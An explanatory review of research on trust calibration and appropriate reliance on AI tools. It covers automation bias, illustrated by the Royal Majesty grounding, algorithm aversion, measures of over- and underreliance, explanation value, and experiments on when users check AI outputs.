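# Trust calibration in the use of AI tools: how verifiability and transparency shape reliance

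## What calibrated trust means

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. The idea grew out of research on autopilots and industrial controllers, and researchers now apply it to AI tools that search, write and advise. For example, a tenant who wants to move out asks an AI assistant how much notice the lease requires. The assistant has a copy of the lease and has answered many earlier questions correctly. It replies that the lease requires 60 days. The tenant can accept the answer and write to the landlord, check it by finding the clause in the 30-page document, or reject it and rely on what a neighbour remembers. If the assistant gets 19 out of 20 such questions right, accepting its answers without checking will usually work out but will occasionally cost a month's rent.

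### Trust and reliance

The tenant's trust is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will help achieve the tenant's goal although the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, in this case accepting the answer and acting on it. According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Circumstances can also lead people to rely on a system they don't fully trust, as when a tenant with a midnight deadline sends the letter while half doubting the answer.

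Some writers use "reliance" for objects and "trust" for agents whose failures feel like betrayal, as *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) points out. For tools, it is more useful to treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because the two can move in opposite directions.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave two errors of reliance their now usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. The same errors occur with individual answers, where accepting a wrong answer is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

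Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. Even a detector that is rarely wrong can raise far more false alarms than true ones when the event it detects is rare. If a smoke detector never misses a fire but goes off wrongly in one check out of 100, and a fire breaks out in one check out of 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for every true one, and people soon ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to the consequences for human performance. Poor reliance may therefore start with decisions made well before anyone uses the tool.

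Lee and See describe good trust by three properties, two of which are calibration and resolution. Calibration is how well trust matches capability. If an assistant is right about 95% of the time, a user who expects that has calibrated trust, and one who expects it never to err overtrusts it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a user trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution.

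Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A tenant shows functional specificity by trusting the assistant to find clauses but not to work out the interest on a deposit. The tenant shows temporal specificity by trusting it less in the week after the landlord issues a new lease that the assistant does not have. Specificity matters because a tenant whose trust is well calibrated on average can know that one answer in 20 is wrong without knowing which one.

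### Automation bias and the Royal Majesty

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Lee and See cite the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes almost hour by hour in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the antenna cable of the GPS receiver came loose. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters DR and SOL on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by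 the estimated positions, and the map on the console looked the same as before. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See say the ship drifted for 24 hours, while the NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34.

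Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the display. They also counted on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but it stayed silent because both now used the same speed and heading data. Loran-C, an independent radio system with stations on land, was also available and gave the ship's true position at the site of the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed.

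Other evidence came in during the last hours. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The NTSB concluded that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

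The NTSB listed overreliance first among the probable causes, but it also listed poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. The board noted in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line that the shipowner had bought none of the training that the autopilot's maker offered. The officers' general opinion of the GPS was reasonable, because it had worked well for three and a half years. But their trust lacked temporal specificity, since it did not change when the receiver's capability collapsed.

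Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The chief officer seems to have shown the weak form, while the second officer, who had heard the lookouts, came closer to the strong one. Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could consult, so someone who accepts a wrong answer with no way of finding out that it is wrong has overrelied but has not shown automation bias.

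In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half the students had an automated aid that issued prompts. The experimenters told them that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

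Yet the students underestimated the aid, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when it was really 94%. They still relied heavily on it when it was wrong, which is the best reason for distinguishing attitude from behaviour. The aid was useful overall, since the aided group got 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that this kind of automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

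### Algorithm aversion

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduces it with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver will probably shrug off the delay, but might hesitate to use the GPS again if it had chosen the detour. The paper reports five studies that tested one cause of this aversion.

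In the first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 such forecasts and saw the true results, while others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Human forecasters made 15 to 29% more error than the model on this task, but people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and human ones. The model did better for 610 of them, yet people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for those who had watched only the model. Seeing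 their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

People do not generally dislike advice from machines. In six experiments, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This conflicts less with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster if they had not seen the model at work, and aversion set in after they saw it err. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate. It was weaker among professional forecasters too, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

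Surveys about who should make a decision measure something other than trust in an algorithm's advice. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries about ten mostly risky decisions, and strong majorities wanted a human to decide. Someone can hold that view and still take an algorithm's advice about the weather.

### Transparency and verifiability

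If people trust an AI system too much in one setting and too little in another, an obvious remedy is to tell them more about it. That can mean several things.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as its workings, sources, confidence or limits. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who can do arithmetic can interpret a formula that adds up eight weighted facts about an applicant. But a system can be quite transparent and still hardly interpretable, such as a neural network whose maker has published all of its billions of adjustable numbers.

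An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced that output. Suppose the tenant's assistant cites clause 9 as its source for the figure of 60 days, but it actually produced the figure because 60 days is common in the leases it was trained on. The explanation is unfaithful, although the figure may well be right.

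Verifiability is how easily a user can establish whether a particular output is correct, and the time and effort this takes is the verification cost. Verifiability does not depend on whether the output comes with an explanation. Suppose a tenant who is moving out asks an AI assistant how long the notice period is, and it replies only "60 days." The tenant cannot see how it reached that answer but can check it against the lease in a few minutes. The tenant then asks whether the landlord would have renewed the lease next year, and the assistant replies "probably not" and gives four sensible reasons. Despite this explanation, the tenant will never find out whether the answer was correct.

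Lee and See divide the information that can support trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly give information about process, while checking an answer gives information about performance, one case at a time. Both help only if someone uses them. On the Royal Majesty, a short walk to the chart room would have let the crew see that the receiver was displaying its own failure and verify the position with Loran-C.

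### From autopilots to language models

Most of these concepts date from a time when automation had a fixed job, such as steering a ship. The designers of an autopilot can list the ways it might fail, and the NTSB thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the weak points of the Royal Majesty's bridge. Users can also learn the list, at least in principle.

The tenant's assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. The same tool can interpret a lease, draft a complaint and plan a move, and nobody can list its failures in advance because nobody knows what the next user will ask. It writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its wording is little help in judging whether an answer is correct. Its errors are also hard to predict. It may interpret a complicated subletting clause correctly and then get the notice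 period wrong, which a human adviser who understood the clause would be unlikely to do.

All of this makes specificity hard to acquire. Experience with the assistant can teach the tenant roughly how often it is right, but much less about where it goes wrong. To learn that, the tenant needs discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The surest way to tell whether the assistant has given the right notice period is to read the lease.

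## How appropriate reliance is measured

Appropriate reliance means relying on a system when one should and not otherwise. To measure it, researchers usually give people a series of cases with known answers, show them an AI's advice and record what they do with it. But researchers disagree about which cases to count and what "should" means, so the same user can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and found three competing definitions and no consensus on which to use.

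### Overreliance and underreliance rates

The simplest measures need only two facts about each case: whether the AI was right and whether the user accepted its answer.

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose the tenant asks the assistant 100 questions and it gets 95 right. If the tenant accepts four of the five wrong answers and rejects 19 of the 95 right ones, the overreliance rate is 80% and the underreliance rate is 20%. A reader who saw only these rates might think the tenant accepted more wrong answers than they rejected right ones, but they accepted four wrong answers and rejected 19 right ones.

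Some researchers use a different formula. Raees and Papangelis, for example, divide the number of correct first answers that a user changed to wrong ones on the AI's advice by the number of cases in which the user and the AI first disagreed. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 20 cases and a user ends up with its answer in 12, six of which the user had first answered correctly. If the two first disagreed in 40 cases overall, overreliance is 60% by the formula above (12/20) and 15% by theirs (6/40). Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

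### Taking the user's first answer into account

A user who accepts a right answer from an AI assistant may have already believed it. If a tenant remembers that the notice period is 60 days and the assistant agrees, researchers can't tell whether the tenant relied on the assistant or on memory. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer both before and after they see the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations.

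| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Judged without the first answer | Judged with the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
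| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

From the four combinations that remain, Schemmer and colleagues construct two measures.

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the user corrected on the AI's advice ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right

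relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the user kept against the AI's advice ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect judgement would score 1 on each. The measures are precise, but they exclude mistakes that the user and the assistant share. If the tenant wrongly remembers 30 days and the assistant wrongly confirms it, the tenant sends an incorrect letter and neither score changes.

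Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave a verdict, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had weighed most in its verdict. RAIR was 29.59% without the highlights and 38.87% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.87% without them and 69.45% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

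Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights reduced underreliance and did not simply make people follow the AI more often. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The RSR figures are uncertain enough that RSR could have fallen by as much as 10 percentage points, which would cancel out the gain in RAIR.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples of similar cases as explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features had mattered, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples may have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

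All these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects it whole. This suits a question about a notice period better than a draft letter of complaint, which may have a sound argument and one false date. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had developed the measures mostly on classification tasks, and that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers as participants.

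### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A user can reduce overreliance by rejecting more AI outputs of every kind, but this increases underreliance. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates a person's general tendency to accept or reject from their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A radar operator who reports every blip will catch every aircraft but raise many false alarms. An operator who gets better at distinguishing aircraft from other blips can catch more aircraft without raising more false alarms.

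For AI advice, this ability is discrimination, and the general leaning is willingness to accept. The standard index of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A user who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. The average of the z values for right and wrong outputs indicates how willing a user is to accept outputs, and is positive for users who lean towards accepting.

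In a hypothetical example, two people use an AI that is right on 80 of 100 cases. Each person is right 70% of the time when working alone, and this rate also holds for the cases where they reject the AI's output and work out the answer themselves. User A accepts nearly every output, while User B is more selective.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance rate) | 80% | 20% |
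| d′ | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Cases right in the end, if the AI is right on 80 of 100 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| Cases right in the end, if the AI is right on 95 of 100 | 94.3 | 90.7 |

User A accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs and rejects four of the 20 wrong ones. A works out the eight rejected cases alone and gets 5.6 of them right on average, for a total of 81.6. User B accepts 60 of the right outputs and rejects 16 of the wrong ones. B works out the 36 rejected cases alone and gets 25.2 right on average, for a total of 85.2. Both score higher than the 80 they would get by accepting every output, and B scores higher than A because B is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

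If the AI is right on 95 cases, B does worse than A, and both do worse than someone who accepts every output. Rejecting a wrong output gains an average of 0.7 correct answers, while rejecting a right one loses 0.3, so rejection improves accuracy only if more than 30% of the rejected outputs are wrong. With the weaker AI, 16 of the 36 outputs that B rejects are wrong (44%), compared with four of about 28 (14%) with the better one.

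User B is still better at telling right outputs from wrong ones and only needs to become more willing to accept them. With the same d′, B could accept 99% of right outputs and 79% of wrong ones, and would then score about 95.4, slightly more than by accepting every output. In this case a sensible policy produces an overreliance rate of 79%, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI and the user are on their own.

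Many studies report measures that reflect how willing people are to follow an AI's advice more than how well they tell good advice from bad. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two common ones: the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing. Neither depends on whether the AI was right, so the paper also reports how often people's final answers were correct when they had first disagreed with the AI.

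Even a measure that accounts for correctness can rise when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). Overall appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. The researchers warn against taking this rise as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

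### Outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance

Under the measures described so far, whether a decision is appropriate depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, where accepting the AI's answer is appropriate if a person can expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejecting it is appropriate otherwise.

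One objection to grading reliance by outcome is that nobody can know whether it was appropriate until the outcome is known. A patient who chooses the best doctor available and has bad luck has not chosen badly. Another objection is that the grade can differ between cases that nobody could tell apart. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and one of them defaults. A bank officer who accepted both predictions would be graded as relying appropriately once and overrelying once, despite having the same information and making the same decision each time.

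A person who is right 60% of the time might use an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI on the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong, grading by outcome counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld think deferring was obviously the right decision, and it is hard to disagree.

A good outcome grade does not guarantee good results either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both of them always recognise when it is right, so they accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake's to 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Their reliance is equally good, but Blake gets 2.5 times as many images wrong. Fok and Weld therefore advise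 researchers to judge the combined performance of the person and the AI.

Strategy grading is difficult because someone must decide what the user could have expected. If the user knows only their own past accuracy and the AI's, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate of the two, and the pair can never outperform it. Knowledge of the particular case can help the pair do better. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that it errs there. The AI's answer can also help. A user who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives can accept its positive answers and scrutinise only the negative ones.

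The two ways of grading can give conflicting results in real experiments. In the hotel review study, Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while participants alone were right on about 55%. A participant who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore the AI. Ignoring it is sound when graded by strategy, but it gives a RAIR of zero.

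Outcome grading is still useful when there are many decisions to grade, because luck distorts the grade of a single decision but largely evens out over hundreds. Calculating d′ also requires knowing which outputs were right. If some errors are impossible to spot, no user will get a perfect score, but researchers can still compare two designs on the same cases. Outcomes also matter for responsibility. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a large ethical difference whether an AI led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

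### Separating the sources of loss

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the idea of grading strategies into a calculation. They start from a contradiction in earlier research. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers grade the same decisions by outcome, the main fault is often accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. For example, with the better AI, User A accepts 80% of the wrong outputs but still does worse than A would by accepting every output.

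To resolve this, Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. Their calculation needs four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker scores by looking at each case and choosing the answer more likely to be right.
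- The constrained benchmark is what the rational decision-maker scores if, when the two answers differ, they must choose the AI's as often as the participants did.
- The actual score is what the participants achieved.

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is 80, the benchmark 90, the constrained benchmark 89 and the actual score 84. Participants gained 4 of the 10 points that good judgement could have added. They lost 1 point because they followed the AI too often or too rarely (a reliance loss of 10%) and 5 points because they followed it on the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 50%).

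Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Explanations had not improved participants' results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making these participants more suspicious of it in general would have helped little.

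In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from consulting them. The participants scored below the baseline in every condition. The task could show whether people deferred to a better judge, but it was a poor test of whether a person and an AI could do better together than either could alone.

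The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, because no case recurs often enough to show how likely each answer is to be right. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker learn from the results of the cases being scored. This exaggerates what a real person could have achieved and so probably inflates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis more cautiously, with similar cases grouped together.

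### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a paper published at a machine learning conference in 2026, extend the approach to explanations. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions and distinguish three quantities:

- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using all the information in each case, compared with always making the best fixed choice.
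- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the improvement that researchers observe when they give the explanation to some people at random and not to others.

An explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer contains no new information, so an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it. People can still benefit because they overlook things. The first two values therefore limit what an explanation can achieve. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends calculating them before running an experiment, since a task where there is little to gain cannot show whether an explanation is useful.

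Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested this on existing data. In sentiment classification, where people judge whether a product review is positive, explanations added almost nothing to what participants could already see, so their behavioural value was close to zero, a change in accuracy of between −0.02 and 0.01. In Lai and Tan's task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 0.10, and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08.

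Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 0.07. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so they cannot have helped people to judge it. They most likely made people more willing to accept advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were. If so, much of the benefit of the genuine highlights may also have come from this willingness. A behavioural value can show that an explanation improved decisions, but not whether it helped people tell good advice from bad or made them more willing to accept advice in general.

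### Stated trust and behaviour

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than recording what they do with its advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested, among other things, how well people's answers predict their behaviour. They recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished, to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. About half gave their own answer before seeing the advice. At the end, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

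Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Stated trust correlated equally weakly with how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing. The two behavioural measures had a correlation of 0.70 with each other, partly because they draw on the same decisions.

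*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice (their agreement rate), which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because random variation weakens correlations. With only 15 cases per person, chance alone could spread agreement rates by up to about 11 percentage points, and the actual spread was 12.5.

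The weak correlation between stated trust and behaviour matters more because the two often respond to different things. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who felt they knew little about the subject reported lower trust but relied on the AI just as much. Asking participants for a first answer increased overreliance but had no overall effect on stated trust. In the hotel review study by Schemmer and colleagues, highlights raised RAIR by nine percentage points, while stated trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them.

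The gap predates recent AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped users judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

A study that measures only stated trust can show how people feel about a tool, which may affect whether they use it at all, but it cannot show that a new design leads them to accept more correct outputs or fewer wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and behaviour where possible. To learn how well people tell correct outputs from wrong ones, researchers must also record which outputs were correct.

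## Why users check some outputs and accept others

Measures of reliance record whether a user accepted a wrong output, but not whether the user checked it first. A user who checked and missed the error needs a better way to check, while one who didn't check may have had a good reason, since most outputs are right and checking takes time.

### When a check is worth its cost

On the simplest account, people check when they expect it to pay. As an illustration, checking an output is worthwhile when

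p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the user sees it, that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong figure in a report would take an hour to fix later, and a five-minute check catches nine errors in ten. A user who believes that one figure in five is wrong can expect to save an average of 10.8 minutes by checking (0.2 × 0.9 × 60), about twice as long as the check takes. If the user believes that only one in 50 is wrong, the expected saving drops to 1.08 minutes, so checking takes more time than it saves.

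With these numbers, a five-minute check is worthwhile if more than about 9% of outputs are wrong, and a one-minute check if more than about 2% are. As a tool becomes more accurate, people have good reason to check it less, unless checking also becomes quicker. A user who sensibly skips the five-minute check at an error rate of 2% will have an overreliance rate of 100%.

The rule gives bad results when the user's beliefs are wrong. Someone who thinks 2% of outputs are wrong when the true figure is 20% will skip checks worth making. People can also misjudge the chance that a check will catch an error (d), as the officers of the Royal Majesty did when they relied on hourly plots that could hardly reveal a GPS error.

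Users don't calculate whether the effort of checking is justified by the consequences of a mistake before they read an email draft. But if their behavior roughly follows that trade-off, they should check more when checking gets easier or mistakes become more serious.

### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so deferring to the AI offered no advantage.

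Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit from the maze, while others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants who saw the path could check the suggestion by following it, without solving the maze themselves.

In Study 1, people who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the path had no detectable effect on overreliance in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. It reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes, where it also raised accuracy. The likely reason is that a small maze takes about as long to solve as to check, while a large one is slow to solve but its highlighted path is still fairly quick to follow.

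Study 2 replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the line, in both the medium and the hard mazes. The directions were no better than having no explanation.

Study 3 was a small exploratory study that tested ways to make errors more obvious in the hardest mazes. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. In another, the line stopped at the wall, which worked better than written directions or no explanation, but not clearly better than the ordinary line.

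In Study 4, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher. The highlighted path seems to have had a larger effect than the higher pay (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the paper's statistical models).

Study 5 measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

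These results fit the cost-benefit account, but the first three studies also have a simpler explanation. People may try to check the suggestion in a large maze and fail, and a highlighted path may help them succeed. In the rule's terms, the path would raise d as well as lower c. Study 4 is better evidence that people choose how hard to check, because a larger bonus does not make a maze easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the account to explain why giving users an AI's explanations had often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone checking an argument about a passage has to read the passage anyway.

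Mazes, however, are an unusually favourable test. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. The highlights in most AI tools show only which parts of an image or text influenced the model's output, and the output can be wrong even when the highlights look sensible. The simulated AI's wrong paths always had a visible flaw, whereas a real system can give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The stakes were also small, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles, which may have made them more willing to check than they would be at work.

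### Habit and forced engagement

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) offer a rival account in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people seldom evaluate individual outputs, and instead form a general impression of whether an AI is worth following and apply it without much thought. Analytical thinking takes effort, which people generally dislike. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found this dislike across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

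The cost-benefit account assumes the same dislike. The two accounts differ on whether people adjust their checking to each output, and therefore on what would help. If people choose when to check, easier checks and higher stakes should change their behaviour, but if they follow a habit, a designer may have to interrupt it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such interruptions, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. With an interruption, people had to click a button to see its suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. In the ordinary conditions, they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence.

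| | No AI | Ordinary conditions | Forced conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced conditions recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them, and they barely changed accuracy overall. Participants in these conditions rejected many more wrong suggestions and a few more right ones, but because the AI was usually right, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time in the ordinary conditions and 67% in the forced ones. For the whole decision, including the replacement, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

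Participants rated the forced designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. The clearer pattern was that individuals who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A product team that chose between designs on user ratings alone might therefore pick the one that leaves people most exposed to errors.

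Participants also reported how much they enjoy mental effort. With forcing, those who enjoy it improved from 2% to 11% correct on the whole decision when the AI was wrong, while the others went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively), so the evidence is mixed on whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort.

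This experiment does not favor either account. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it take more time or effort to simply rely on the AI. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds saves little time by not thinking.

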